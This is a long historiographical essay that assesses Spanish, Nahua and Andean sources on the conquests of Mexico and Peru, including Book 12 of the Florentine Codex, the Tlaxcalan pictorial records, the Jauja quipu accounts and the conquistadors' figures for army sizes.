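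Historians also differ on where to begin and end the story. Seed objects to making Cajamarca the starting point of Spanish Peru. According to Dyck, R. Alan Covey does not treat the capture as the crowning achievement of the invasion. Jared Diamond's well-known retelling largely stops at the capture.

### What the accounts can establish

Spanish and Andean writers agree that Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards, that a friar spoke to him about a foreign god, and that the Spaniards attacked and captured him before the two sides had reached any understanding. Most also say that a book ended up on the ground. Hernando and Xerez, who both defended the attack, establish that the Spaniards had planned it and met almost no resistance in the square. The capture therefore can't show how well an Inca army fought.

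Nobody can recover Valverde's words as Atahualpa heard them, and writers disagree on whether the interpreter was Felipillo or Martinillo. Nor can anyone say what Atahualpa would have done with the Spaniards if he had left the square free. The Spaniards had months to question him after his capture. According to Hernando, he answered that one of his captains had told him the Christians were no warriors and that two hundred men could beat them all. In Xerez's account, Atahualpa also blames captains who made light of the Spaniards, but adds that he has now seen how good and daring they are. The claim about the captains may well be true, since it would explain why he came. There is more reason to doubt the praise, because Atahualpa was a prisoner speaking through an interpreter and Xerez was his captor's secretary.

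## Nahua accounts of the fall of Tenochtitlan

The surviving Nahua accounts of the war date from the 1540s onwards. Before the conquest, Nahuas recorded their history in painted signs along a timeline. Speakers used the signs to recite a *xiuhpohualli*, or yearly account, and took turns giving different views of the same events. Friars began teaching a few pupils the Roman alphabet soon after the war, but adapting it to the sounds of Nahuatl took years. The fullest surviving Nahuatl histories of the conquest come from Tlatelolco, the smaller of the two Mexica cities.

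### How Book 12 was made

The longest Nahua account is Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, the encyclopedia of Nahua life that the friar Sahagún directed. Sahagún worked with men who had studied at the college in Tlatelolco, which the Franciscans opened in 1536 for the sons of Nahua nobles. Terraciano (2014), in *Narrativas de Tlatelolco sobre la Conquista de Mexico*, dates the first writing of Book 12 to about 1555. Sahagún recalled that the native governor of Tlatelolco had assigned him eight or ten leading men who knew the old customs. Magaloni Kerpel notes in *Powerful Words and Eloquent Images* that he also named four Nahua scholars, whom he called his "principal grammarians". The team finished the surviving copy in 1577, so a statement in it may date from any time between about 1555 and 1577.

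Each page of the Florentine Codex has a Nahuatl column and a Spanish version by Sahagún. The Spanish is much shorter, and Nahua painters filled the leftover space with pictures (Richter, Houtrouw and Fitzgerald, *Competing Narratives on the Conquest of Mexico*, 2020). The historian James Lockhart translated the two columns separately in *We People Here* (1993). The Getty Research Institute's *Digital Florentine Codex* (2023) now lets readers compare both columns with the pictures, and it credits Antonio Valeriano and other Nahuas as authors alongside Sahagún.

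The chapter on the dead Moctezuma shows how far the three can differ. Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 23* gives Lockhart's translation beside the originals. In the Nahuatl, the Spaniards leave the bodies of Moctezuma and Itzquauhtzin, the governor of Tlatelolco, at the water's edge. People hurry Moctezuma's body away and burn it. It sizzles and stinks, and bystanders scold him, saying he "made the whole world fear him" and punished people for invented offences. Others weep as they take Itzquauhtzin by boat "here to Tlatelolco", where they burn him with great splendour in the temple courtyard and nobody curses him.

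In Sahagún's Spanish text, both men receive the ceremonies due to great lords, and the scolding is reduced to a remark that some spoke ill of Moctezuma because he had been very cruel. The picture shows Spaniards throwing the two bodies into the water. Neither column of this chapter states who killed them. Anyone who cites "the Florentine Codex" on Moctezuma's death therefore needs to specify the Nahuatl column, the Spanish column or the picture.

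### The annals and the date 1528

The Annals of Tlatelolco are shorter and probably older than Book 12. They survive in Paris on native bark paper, and no Spaniard seems to have supervised the writing. Ernst Mengin, who published a facsimile in 1945, dated them to 1528, only seven years after the siege. He took the date from a second manuscript, a copy probably made in the seventeenth century. Lockhart put the original at about 1545, and Terraciano agrees that 1528 is too early. The slow spread of alphabetic writing supports a later date, because a Nahua writing in 1528 would have needed to master a script that his teachers were still adapting. The later copy contains passages missing from the older manuscript, including one about a Spanish banner that a Tlatelolca warrior captured.

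The Codex Aubin gives the view from Tenochtitlan. Its main writer worked in the 1560s and 1570s. Wikipedia's *Aubin Codex* reports Lockhart's opinion that this writer came from the city's San Juan Moyotlan district. Domingo Chimalpahin, a Nahua historian from Chalco who spent most of his life in Tenochtitlan, copied and compiled older annals in the early seventeenth century.

A late manuscript can contain early material. In *The 1522 Collective*, the opening of a 2025 collection on early Nahuatl texts, Townsend points to the story of Chimalaxochitzin, a Mexica noblewoman captured in a war long before the Spaniards came. Part of it appears in almost the same words in the Codex Aubin and in Chimalpahin's work, so both writers were evidently passing on an older text and are not independent sources for that story.

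### Tlatelolca against Tenochca

The people of Tenochtitlan, who called themselves Tenochca, shared an island and a patron god with the neighbouring Tlatelolca. But in 1473 the Tenochca ruler Axayacatl defeated Tlatelolco, killed its king and imposed tribute. Tlatelolca writers were still angry about this after the Spanish conquest, which largely explains why Book 12 describes tears for Itzquauhtzin and insults for Moctezuma.

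The insults are harder to dismiss as local spite because the Codex Aubin has a similar scene. In its Nahuatl text, a man named Apanecatl carries Moctezuma's body on his back from place to place. People chase him away at Huitzillan and shoot arrows at him at Ecatitlan. Since this version comes from Moctezuma's own city, it is fairly good evidence that some of the Mexica refused to honour him. Still, both texts date from decades after the defeat, when people in either city could find it convenient to blame a dead ruler.

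Local loyalty had a stronger effect on accounts of Cuauhtemoc, whom Cortés hanged on the way to Honduras in 1525. A list of Tlatelolco's rulers, attached to the Annals, lists him as king of Tlatelolco from 1515. Its leader of the Tenochca is a scheming dwarf with calves as round as balls. When nobody invites the dwarf to a feast, he tells Malintzin that Cuauhtemoc means to kill the Spaniards, and Cortés hangs Cuauhtemoc and two other kings without questioning them. In Chimalpahin's version, the informer has nearly the same name but comes from Tlatelolco.

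Cortés also reported an informer with a similar name, who showed him the supposed plot in drawings on paper, so there probably was such a man. His home city is much less certain, since each city's tradition says he came from the other. The claim about 1515 is false, since Book 12 and the Annals, both also from Tlatelolco, name Itzquauhtzin as its ruler when the Spaniards arrived. According to Chimalpahin, Cuauhtemoc did have a Tlatelolca mother, which gave Tlatelolco some claim to him. The list ends with Cortés and Malintzin sailing to Spain with two Tlatelolca warriors hidden below deck, but Malintzin never went to Spain. Terraciano thinks one of the warriors, Ecatzin, or his descendants may have helped shape the story.

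### How the Spaniards became gods

Many readers know the conquest through the story that Moctezuma took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, a god who had sailed east and promised to return. The historian Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, argues that the story grew up after the conquest. Put in date order, the texts support her:

- **Before 1519.** In the surviving painted books and temple remains, Quetzalcoatl is a feathered serpent who can also be the wind. Nahuas associated him with years named One Reed, and 1519 was one. There is no evidence of a myth in which he leaves or comes back.
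- **1520.** The ancestral lord of Moctezuma's speech in the Second Letter is a man, and Cortés never claimed that anyone had taken him for a god.
- **The first decades after the conquest.** Several texts mention a wandering hero called Topiltzin or Huemac, and a few say that he will return. Writers began to call him Quetzalcoatl only in the 1540s, and not yet in Nahuatl.
- **About 1541.** The Franciscan Motolinía writes that the Mexicans were expecting Quetzalcoatl and took the white sails for his temples. After the Spaniards had landed, he adds, people decided that they were many gods.
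- **1552.** Gómara prints the cry "These men are gods!"
- **From about 1555.** In Book 12, Moctezuma sends the newcomers the costumes of several gods and concludes that Quetzalcoatl has arrived.

Susan Gillespie studied every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl and found the complete story only in Sahagún's work of the 1560s. An early draft of that work shows one way the story took shape. In the 1550s, Sahagún's aides at Tepepolco described Quetzalcoatl as one god among others. Sahagún liked the idea of a departed king, and in the margin he called Quetzalcoatl, in Spanish, "another Hercules, a great wizard". Townsend found that the aides later translated Sahagún's marginal notes into Nahuatl and added them to the text, leaving out Hercules. A statement written in Nahuatl can therefore have come from a Spanish friar.

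The omens have a similar problem. Book 12 opens with eight of them, including a flame in the night sky, a temple that catches fire by itself and a woman who weeps at night for her children. Gómara had already published a chapter of signs in 1552, which also included lights in the east. Felipe Fernández-Armesto noticed that the omens in Book 12 closely match passages in Greek and Latin books that Sahagún's students could read, and Townsend adds that they do not appear in other Nahuatl texts. She suggests that the students included them because their fathers and grandfathers were nobles and priests whose job had been to foresee disasters, and it was less shameful for these men to have read the signs and despaired than to have seen nothing coming. This explains the omens well, but she has no direct evidence of the motive.

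Townsend also points out that in Book 12 people take Juan de Grijalva for Quetzalcoatl when he lands in 1518, which undermines the supposed coincidence of Cortés's arriving in the right year. Her argument about Cholula is weaker. She says that the city, the only one in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was a leading god, was also the only one to mount a concerted attack on Cortés on his march inland. But the Spaniards justified their massacre there by claiming that such an attack was under way, and many historians doubt that claim.

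Lockhart approached the question through wills, lawsuits and church records from the 1550s, in which Nahuas pursue the interests of their own altepetl and treat Spanish novelties as variants of things they already knew. He thought it very unlikely that the same people had spent the previous twenty-five years in amazement at the Spaniards. This is a good argument against lasting awe, but it can't rule out a few weeks of confusion in 1519.

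### What "teotl" could mean

The best evidence that Nahuas did to some degree believe the Spaniards were gods is that they called them *teteo*, the plural of *teotl*, which Alonso de Molina's dictionary of 1571 translates as "god". Bernal Díaz remembered hearing the word during the war and spelled it *teules*. Terraciano shows that Book 12, the Annals and the list of rulers use *teotl* for Cortés and other Spaniards, sometimes even common soldiers, but never for a Nahua, not even Cuauhtemoc. The word was more than a polite title, since Nahuatl had other words for "lord" and "ruler".

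Franciscan influence doesn't explain the word either, because friars discouraged its use for the Christian God. The word also appears in Tenochtitlan's Codex Aubin, where Moctezuma worries that the "deer" of the *teteo*, the Spaniards' horses, have had nothing to eat for two days.

A *teotl* did not have to be good, all-powerful or worshipped. Lockhart admitted that scholars were far from understanding the word's full range of meanings. Nahuas also used it in compounds for awesome things, such as *teoatl*, the sea. According to the Annals of Cuauhtitlan, from a town north-west of the lake, people called the Spaniards *teteo*, the plural of *teotl*, because they took them for "owl-men". These were malevolent creatures of the night, and the friars adopted their name for the devil. Nahuas knew that *teteo* could die. In the list of rulers, Malintzin asks Ecatzin how many of them he has killed,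 and he answers that he doesn't count while he is running.

Many Nahuas probably thought, at least at first, that the strangers had some dangerous power. This doesn't mean that they recognised a particular god, or that the belief stopped them from fighting. The texts that contain the word date from more than twenty years after 1519, so no one can say how soon it came into use or what people meant by it at the time.

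### *Visión de los vencidos*

Most modern readers met these texts through *Visión de los vencidos* ("The Vision of the Vanquished"), an anthology that the Mexican historian Miguel León-Portilla published in 1959. At the time, most histories of the conquest still relied on Spanish accounts. An English translation, *The Broken Spears*, followed in 1962, and the book has appeared in at least a dozen languages. León-Portilla took most of it from the Florentine Codex and added passages from the Annals of Tlatelolco and from two histories in Spanish, one of them by Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl of Texcoco.

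Alva Ixtlilxochitl's ancestor, the prince Ixtlilxochitl, had fought beside Cortés, and the Tlatelolca despised the Tenochca, so the title is misleading in suggesting that all these people lost the war and saw it in the same way. Terraciano thinks the Tlatelolca would have found it insulting to be lumped together with their neighbours as "Indians". Townsend objects that León-Portilla also presented statements from the 1550s as if they recorded what Moctezuma had felt in 1519. Historians followed him, and Hugh Thomas's history of the conquest describes Moctezuma considering hiding in a cave as if someone had recorded this at the time.

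The English title of Miguel León-Portilla's anthology, *The Broken Spears*, comes from a mistranslation. John Schwaller traced it to a line in the Annals of Tlatelolco that mentions crushed bones. León-Portilla's teacher, Ángel María Garibay, had misread *omitl* ("bone") as *mitl* ("arrow"). León-Portilla then chose a Spanish word for "dart", and his English translator, who did not consult a specialist in Nahuatl, turned it into "spear". The anthology gave Nahua writers a worldwide readership and is still a good place to start, but a claim taken from it should be checked in the original text, with attention to which altepetl (city-state) the writer came from.

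### Where Book 12 is strongest

Lockhart noticed that Book 12 resembles a fable up to the killings at Toxcatl, with comets and a ruler sick with fear, and then reads more like a military record, full of place names, warriors' names and particular skirmishes. Townsend attributes the change to who was still alive in the 1550s. The old men of Tlatelolco could have fought in the siege when they were young, but they had not sat in Moctezuma's council, and the war had killed his closest advisers. The first half is therefore very poor evidence for what Moctezuma believed, but the second is among the best evidence for how the defenders experienced the siege.

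Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 29* presents Lockhart's translation of the Nahuatl account of smallpox beside Sahagún's account. In the Nahuatl, the sick cannot turn over or raise their heads, and many starve because nobody can look after them. Some have only scattered pustules and suffer little. The epidemic lasts sixty days and moves on towards Chalco. The Nahua writers give two different months for its start, but these were adjacent twenty-day months, so the date is probably accurate to within a few weeks. They add that the disease greatly weakened the Mexica warriors, which Sahagún omits.

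The same chapter reflects local pride. In its account of the first clash of the siege, near Tlatelolco, the Spaniards retreat and none of the Mexica die. This may be true of a skirmish, but veterans also like to remember battles this way. Book 12 and the Annals agree that Tlatelolca warriors fought bravely, but this is weak evidence because both accounts come from the same town. The Codex Aubin is more useful here because its Tenochca writer also mentions Ecatzin, and credits him with warning Moctezuma before Toxcatl.

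These writers did more than repeat what the friars taught them. Spaniards constantly described the conquest as the arrival of Christianity, but Terraciano finds no such description in the Tlatelolco texts, even though Sahagún's aides worked for a Franciscan. The Annals mention "Christians" twice, once when they are searching women's bodies for gold and once when the Tlatelolca, who have gone home after the surrender, are relieved that the Christians have stayed in Coyoacan.

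## The indigenous allies' claim to have won the wars

The Tlatelolca wrote about a war they had lost. Other Nahuas had fought on the winning side, and within a generation they were telling the king of Spain that they had won the war for him. Like the conquistadors, they wanted honours, protection and tax relief, and they argued for them in much the same way, so the tests for a probanza also apply to their petitions.

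### Tlaxcala's record

Of the indigenous allies, Tlaxcala had the strongest case for having won the wars, but it had begun by attacking Cortés. He told the king that in September 1519 warriors killed two of his horses in the first clash and then attacked his camp in large numbers. He burned villages in reply and cut off the hands of some fifty men he took for spies. Then the Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, came to make peace. The Aztec empire had surrounded Tlaxcala and cut off its salt and cotton, so the Tlaxcalan rulers had good reason to want powerful allies. They gave noblewomen to the Spanish captains, including Luisa Tecuilvaztzin, who lived with Pedro de Alvarado for years.

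The Tlaxcalans later claimed that they had set terms for their help. At an inquiry in 1565, witnesses testified that Cortés had promised Tlaxcala freedom from tribute and authority over neighbouring cities. Cortés's letters mention no such bargain, and the witnesses were speaking some forty-five years later for the city that stood to gain. But in July 1520 Cortés had just fled Tenochtitlan with the remains of an army, and the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed it, so they probably asked for something in return.

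In 1535 Charles V granted Tlaxcala a coat of arms and promised that the crown would never give the city away, which kept it from being granted to an encomienda holder. Tlaxcala still owed a yearly tribute in maize. Its council sent several delegations to Spain to defend and extend its privileges, and in 1552 the councillors discussed sending the emperor a painting of the war.

That plan probably led to the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a painted cloth nearly five metres high. According to the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, it had 87 scenes, and the council had three copies made as part of an appeal for more rights. One was for Charles V, and all three are lost. Most people know the scenes from Alfredo Chavero's 1892 edition. *Distorsión y silencio en el Lienzo de Tlaxcala (1892) de Alfredo Chavero* argues that this edition suppressed basic parts of the Tlaxcalan account to suit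 the nationalism of the Mexican government of the day.

Diego Muñoz Camargo, the son of a Spaniard and a Tlaxcalan woman, gave Philip II a manuscript with 156 drawings in 1585. It is a safer source for the pictures. Wake found that 80 of the drawings closely match the Lienzo and come in the same order, so the two works count as one source. Noticonquista (2021) traces both to murals in Tlaxcala.

Much of Tlaxcala's case is in the drawings that accompany Muñoz Camargo's text. Brotherston and Gallegos compared the two and found that the last hundred drawings cover the second advance on Tenochtitlan and the conquests that followed. The text mentions these events only occasionally or in a different order. The drawings showed the king that Tlaxcalans had kept fighting for him long after 1521, as far away as Guatemala.

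The pictures largely leave out the fighting of September 1519. An early Tlaxcalan painting shows Cortés's party riding up with lances while Malintzin walks ahead and points to a noble waiting with baskets and a heap of birds. University of Texas Libraries' *Hernan Cortés, his men, and Malintzin meet a Tlaxcaltec noble at Atlihuetzia* dates the painting to about 1530–1540. The Lienzo also begins the alliance with greetings and gifts, then adds the baptism of Tlaxcala's rulers. Cortés doesn't mention such a baptism, though he would have been glad to report one to the king.

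Muñoz Camargo admits some fighting but blames it on the Otomi, a people whom Tlaxcala had settled along its border. Cortés reports hearing a similar excuse during the war, when messengers told him after the first clash that local communities had attacked without their lords' permission. In Muñoz Camargo's account of Cholula, which the American Historical Association's *What Happened in Cholula* gives in English, the Tlaxcalans are already calling on Saint James.

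Historians also cannot use the pictures to count soldiers. Noticonquista points out that Tlaxcalans outnumber Spaniards in every battle scene, and in some the only Spaniard is Cortés on his horse. The scenes of Guatemala that Dyck describes also show a single mounted Spaniard among crowds of indigenous warriors on both sides. Since no Spaniard invaded Guatemala alone, the rider must represent a company. The drawings are good evidence that Tlaxcalans took part in these campaigns, particularly where Spanish records agree, but poor evidence of how the alliance began.

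### Huejotzingo and Xochimilco

Huejotzingo, a Nahua city near Tlaxcala, also sent men to the war. In 1560 its council wrote to Philip II in Nahuatl, and Macmillan's *Letter to the King of Spain* reprints an English translation. The councillors wanted relief from a new tribute of 14,800 pesos a year plus maize. They had been paying 2,050 pesos, so their complaint of a sevenfold rise was accurate.

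They claimed to have walked twenty leagues to greet Cortés and never to have attacked a Spaniard. They had carried the wounded on their backs and supplied wood and pitch for the ships that fought on the lake. Their rulers had gone to war in person. They had also served in Michoacán, Jalisco, Pánuco, Oaxaca, Tehuantepec and Guatemala.

In much of the letter, the councillors attack Tlaxcala. They wrote that the Tlaxcalans "made war and fought for fifteen days" although Huejotzingo had urged them not to. They also wrote that the Tlaxcalans had run away in many places, and that the Spaniards had hanged several Tlaxcalan nobles for fighting badly. Later, according to the councillors, the Tlaxcalans had rejected the friars, and some of their nobles had been burned or hanged for it.

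Several of these accusations from Tlaxcala's rival hold up when checked against other sources. Cortés and Díaz both describe the fighting of 1519, which Tlaxcala's painters left out. Díaz also reports that Cortés hanged Xicotencatl the Younger in 1521 for leaving the army, though this accounts for only one noble, and the accusation mentions several. Muñoz Camargo, Tlaxcala's own historian, supports the rival's account of executions over religion, since his drawings show friars having Tlaxcalan nobles executed for returning to their old gods.

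The councillors were less careful in their claims about themselves. If the translators have correctly filled a gap in the sentence, the councillors claimed that only Huejotzingo joined the later conquests, which is false. Their claim to have served in Jalisco has better support. In a 1531 lawsuit over tribute, the town listed what it had supplied for Nuño de Guzmán's campaign in the west, including a banner of the Virgin. The lawsuit came 29 years before the letter and concerned a different dispute. The king did not grant the relief the councillors asked for.

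The lords of Xochimilco, a city on the southern lakeshore, wrote to Philip II in 1563 about their lands and privileges. They claimed that they had never resisted Cortés and had given him canoes, food and warriors for the siege. They added that the Tlaxcalans had come a long way and were exhausted, so after God it was Xochimilco that had really helped him.

The lords' denial that Xochimilco resisted Cortés is untrue. In April 1521 he had to fight his way into the city, where his horse collapsed and warriors nearly captured him. By his own account, a Tlaxcalan rescued him. But he also reports that Xochimilco joined him once the siege of Tenochtitlan had begun, so its claim to have helped is sound. The lords omitted only their city's earlier resistance, as the Tlaxcalans had omitted theirs.

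### Texcoco and Quauhquechollan

Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl made Texcoco's case in the early seventeenth century, when everyone who had fought was dead. In his history, his ancestor Prince Ixtlilxochitl is Cortés's indispensable partner. The prince raises and feeds the armies, and the Spaniards then forget him. Alva Ixtlilxochitl complained that the prince's descendants lived in poverty. His own family was defending its lands and noble title at Teotihuacan, and in 1608 he had indigenous town councils certify that his account was true.

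Alva Ixtlilxochitl's account is late and self-interested, and he had read Gómara, but Cortés's Third Letter supports its central point. Cortés names the prince Ixtlilxochitl, describes him as a brave man in his early twenties whom everyone loved and feared, and reports that he brought a large force to the siege. Cortés had no reason to share the credit, so Ixtlilxochitl was very likely an important commander. The letter doesn't confirm the private conversations and single combats that his descendant described some ninety years later.

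The people of Quauhquechollan, south of modern Puebla, painted their story on a cotton cloth as a network of roads and battles. Florine Asselbergs showed in *Conquered Conquistadors* (2004) that most of the cloth follows Jorge de Alvarado's invasion of Guatemala in the late 1520s. Scholars had long thought the places on it were towns in central Mexico. The painters gave their own warriors pale skin and Spanish swords, and their Maya enemies brown skin. In the largest scene, Cortés embraces the ruler of Quauhquechollan.

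Cortés's account supports Quauhquechollan's claim to have been an ally. He wrote that in 1520 the town's lords secretly asked him for help against a Mexica garrison and began fighting it before his men arrived. It is less clear why the warriors shown on the Lienzo de Quauhquechollan, a painted cloth, joined the campaign in Guatemala. Their leader, Jorge de Alvarado, held the town in encomienda and collected its tribute. They may have gone willingly, as the painters evidently wished to remember, but he could also have ordered them to go. The cloth includes no written request, so it is uncertain what favour they wanted, if any.

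### The knotted accounts of Jauja

The lords of the Jauja valley in central Peru, whom the Incas had conquered, sided with the Spaniards early. In the 1550s and early 1560s they gave royal judges accounts read from quipus to support their claims to reward. One account, dated 1554, comes from Hatun Xauxa, one of the valley's three divisions, and appears in the Khipu Field Guide's *Khipu Recitation*. In more than eleven thousand words, it lists what the lords had given the Spaniards, or lost to them, since Pizarro was at Cajamarca.

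The lords separated gifts from plunder. When Pizarro stopped at Jauja on his way to Cuzco, they gave him 12,406 *fanegas* of maize (a fanega was about a bushel and a half), and his soldiers took another 21,563. The people are in the account as well:

| Occasion | People given or taken | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Pizarro's first stay at Jauja | 589 men and 437 women as servants | The Spaniards took all of them away |
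| Battle with the Inca general Quizo Yupanqui, 1536 | 735 men | 36 died, with 29 of the 30 Spaniards beside them |
| Siege of Lima, 1536 | 193 men | 11 died |
| Captain Mercadillo's expedition over the Andes | 315 porters | All but 4 died |

These figures are better evidence than a chronicler's general statement that the people of Jauja were helpful, because someone writing from memory would be unlikely to recall details such as 185 pairs of sandals. The goods also come in much the same order each time, with animals and cloth before maize, quinoa and potatoes, and pots before firewood, which suggests that someone was reading from cords. Murra (2024), in *The Ethno-Categories of a Regional Khipu*, reconstructed the lords' quipu from the Spanish text and studied what it might show about Andean thought.

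Cieza de León, an outside witness, also described in about 1553 how a lord in Jauja had shown him a quipu of everything the lord had given the Spaniards, as Spalding notes. It may not have been the same quipu, but lords in the valley were keeping such records before these petitions reached the judges.

Itemised figures can still be wrong, because the quipu's keepers worked for the lords and hardly any Spaniard could check the knots. A reader recited them in Quechua, an interpreter translated, and a notary wrote down the Spanish, so mistakes could enter at every stage. Under the Incas, officials had kept duplicate quipus as a check, but by the 1550s there was no Inca governor to keep the second copy.

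Some entries look doubtful. The goods given to the captains Pedro de Puelles and Mercado fill 22 entries, as do those given to Governor Vaca de Castro on his way to Lima. The numbers match in 21 of them, including 450 eggs and 30,541 loads of grass. The exception is maize, with 3,762 fanegas in the first list and 762 in the second. The first list also has 1,041 jars of maize beer where the second has jars of water. Somebody probably read or copied the same list twice. Hatun Xauxa is recorded as sending exactly 863 men to each of six battles, but according to the list, its lords had set aside that number of men for war. The figure is therefore a quota, and the true turnout may have varied.

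Other entries are physically impossible or nearly so. During his first stay, Pizarro supposedly received 321,354 loads of straw for bedding and stables. Even with four hundred Spaniards, that would be about eight hundred loads each. The lords also gave Captain Alonso de Alvarado five hens, the first in the highlands, and 811 eggs. Either other birds laid most of the eggs or the number is wrong.

The stories are even less reliable than the numbers. In them, the men of Hatun Xauxa kill the Inca general Quizquiz in two different battles, while Spanish chroniclers report that his own officers killed him near Quito. Politics also affected the choice of words. The people of Jauja may well have felt robbed by both sides, but governors loyal to the king are always described as receiving gifts, even when they need two thousand porters. Only the rebels Gonzalo Pizarro and Francisco de Carvajal, who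 had lost by 1554, are said to have "robbed" the valley.

### The skeletons at Puruchuco

The 193 men of Hatun Xauxa fought near Lima in 1536, when an Inca army attacked the city. Archaeologists have excavated two cemeteries from about that time at Puruchuco, in Lima's present-day suburbs. In *Violence and weapon‐related trauma at Puruchuco‐Huaquerones, Peru*, Murphy, Gaither and colleagues (2010) examined the remains of 258 people over fifteen and found that 48 had injuries from around the time of death.

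In the cemetery where people had buried bodies hurriedly in shallow graves, about 30 of the 120 skeletons had violent injuries. Bower, in *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence*, describes five that Spanish weapons probably injured, including a skull with two holes like those from an early gun and another with three small rectangular openings such as a steel spike would make. Maces, clubs and other Inca weapons probably caused many of the remaining injuries. In the other cemetery, 18 of 138 people had died violently, all from Inca weapons.

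NOVA's *The Producer's Story*, about an earlier film on the site, reports that three out of 70 people were clearly killed by Spanish weapons. The later count of five in 120 is almost the same proportion.

The researchers suggest that people from communities allied with the Spaniards struck many of the blows, or that Spaniards borrowed Inca weapons. The first explanation fits the Jauja accounts, which put Andean warriors on the Spanish side at Lima. But people in the second cemetery also died from Inca weapons, with no sign of Spaniards, and the researchers link those deaths to conflicts between Andean communities. A skull fracture can show what kind of weapon caused it, but not which side the attacker was on. The pottery dates the burials only to between 1470 and 1540, so the link with the siege is plausible but unproven.

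Even so, the bones are hard to reconcile with the claim that Spanish steel won the wars. None of them had sword cuts, although Spanish writers emphasized their swords. Swords could still have killed people here, because wounds to soft tissue leave no mark on a skeleton and families may have recovered only some of the dead. But most of the visible wounds probably came from weapons that Andeans had used for centuries.

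### Who used whom

Historians used to write of Cortés recruiting allies, as if the idea had been his. Restall did so in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* in 2003. Dyck reports that in the afterword to the 2021 edition, Restall called the phrase "native allies" too centred on the Spaniards, because local leaders had often been the ones who made the alliance. The leaders of Quauhquechollan, for example, did so. Rinke likewise argues that the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found them useful.

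*Indian Conquistadors* (2007), a collection edited by Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk, extends the argument beyond Tenochtitlan by following Nahua, Zapotec and Mixtec fighters into Guatemala, Oaxaca, Yucatán and western Mexico. In it, Oudijk and Restall argue that the war grew out of older Mesoamerican practice, in which a rising power drew its defeated or frightened neighbours into the next campaign, and that the Spaniards joined this existing system. Lovell, Lutz and Kramer similarly judge that the conquest of Guatemala was as "much (and at times more) an Indigenous enterprise as a Spanish one".

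The word "ally" covers people with very different amounts of choice. Tlaxcala's rulers debated whether to help Cortés and could have refused, whereas Lovell counts 1,184 indigenous people whom Pedro de Alvarado forced to go with him to Ecuador. The men of Hatun Xauxa were sometimes both allies and forced labourers on the same march. According to their quipu account, Alonso de Alvarado was taking 532 of them towards Cuzco in chains, even though their chief was an ally and was travelling with them. When they met an Inca force, Alvarado had the men unchained, they fought and won, and he then made them carry loads again.

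Alliances could also collapse. The Kaqchikel Maya helped Pedro de Alvarado against their K'iche rivals in 1524 and later rose against him. Lovell, Lutz and Kramer reject as too simple the label "Tlaxcalans of Guatemala", which later writers used to cast the Kaqchikels as traitors to the Maya. The Kaqchikels had used the Spaniards against an old enemy and then couldn't get rid of them.

"Indigenous conquest" is therefore a good description of who did most of the fighting, and often of who chose the enemy, but a poor one of the settlement that followed. The Tlaxcalans wanted Tenochtitlan destroyed, and in 1521 it was, though nobody in Tlaxcala could have known then how many Spaniards would come. They kept their own council and most of their land, and Rinke thinks that life improved for some Nahuas, at least for a while. Yet by 1560 the councillors of Huejotzingo, which had also been on the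 winning side, were begging the Spanish king to lower their taxes. In Guatemala, Nahua and Zapotec veterans and their sons, who called themselves conquistadors, went to court in 1564 to claim exemption from tribute, and the case continued into the 1570s.

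## Checking the sizes of armies and the counts of the dead

Cortés told the king that more than 120,000 indigenous allies went with him to attack the town of Izúcar in the autumn of 1520. If so, the Spaniards were a tiny part of their own army. But in the same letter he claimed that over 149,000 Tlaxcalans had attacked his camp the year before, which few historians now believe. Both figures need the same checks, even though the first undermines the story that a handful of heroic Spaniards won the conquest and the second supports it.

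### What each writer claimed

| | Cortés | Gómara | Bernal Díaz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcalans in the first large battle, September 1519 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Tlaxcalans in the attack on the camp soon afterwards | over 149,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Enemy at Otumba, July 1520 | no number | 200,000 | no number |
| Spaniards killed in the flight from Tenochtitlan | over 150 | 450 | over 870, including Otumba |
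| Allies killed in the flight | over 2,000 | 4,000 | over 1,200, including Otumba |
| Allies at the siege, 1521 | 75,000 at the start, over 150,000 at the end | 200,000 | about 24,000 at the start |
| Mexica dead in the siege | 52,000 killed or captured on two days, over 50,000 dead of hunger and bad water | 100,000, besides hunger and disease | no number |

Cortés describes enemy armies as enormous and his own losses as tiny. He writes that 100,000 warriors surrounded him until an hour before sunset, and that he held them off with thirteen horsemen, forty archers, half a dozen cannon and five or six muskets, and none of his men were hurt. He adds that it "truly appeared that it was God who battled for us". A larger Tlaxcalan army made that claim more convincing. It also made the Tlaxcalans a more valuable gift to Charles, whose vassals they became a few days later.

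Some numbers in the letter are plainly rhetorical. During the fighting in Tenochtitlan, Mexica leaders supposedly told Cortés they had calculated that they would win even if 25,000 of them died for every Spaniard. With only five hundred Spaniards alive, that ratio would have meant 12.5 million Mexica dead.

Gómara worked largely from Cortés, and his count of 150,000 enemy warriors looks like Cortés's 149,000 rounded up, so it does not confirm the figure. Díaz cut enemy numbers to a third or a half, partly because he enjoyed correcting Gómara, but he raised the number of Spanish dead, which made the survivors seem more deserving. He also counted fewer allies. Fifty Totonac warriors and two hundred porters join the march inland in Robert Kerr's version of his book, published in *A General History and Collection of Voyages and Travels*. Cortés had seven hundred allies with him when he burned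 villages in Tlaxcala. More may have joined on the way, but Díaz had little reason to keep track of them.

In *Rebecca Storey discusses the population of Mesoamerica*, Storey sees no reason to think the Spaniards meant any of their numbers to be accurate. That is fair for their counts of enemy armies but too sweeping for counts of their own men, because captains had to feed and pay them.

Even an accurate headcount could mislead, because it didn't show how skilled the soldiers were. According to HistoryNet, most of the Maya army that Cortés beat on the coast in 1519 consisted of conscripted commoners, not professional soldiers. He based his expectations on that victory, so the Tlaxcalans' skill surprised him.

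### An army of 100,000 on the road

The historian Ross Hassig tests such figures by considering how far an army could travel and how much its soldiers consumed. The *Oxford Handbook of the Aztecs* (2016) quotes his point that an army can advance only so far in a day, whatever god it fights for, and that "every soldier consumes a certain amount of food and drink".

An army of 100,000 men marching four abreast, with two metres between ranks, would form 25,000 ranks and stretch 50 kilometres. At four kilometres an hour, the column would take 12.5 hours to pass a point, so the last men would leave camp about when the first finished a very long day's march.

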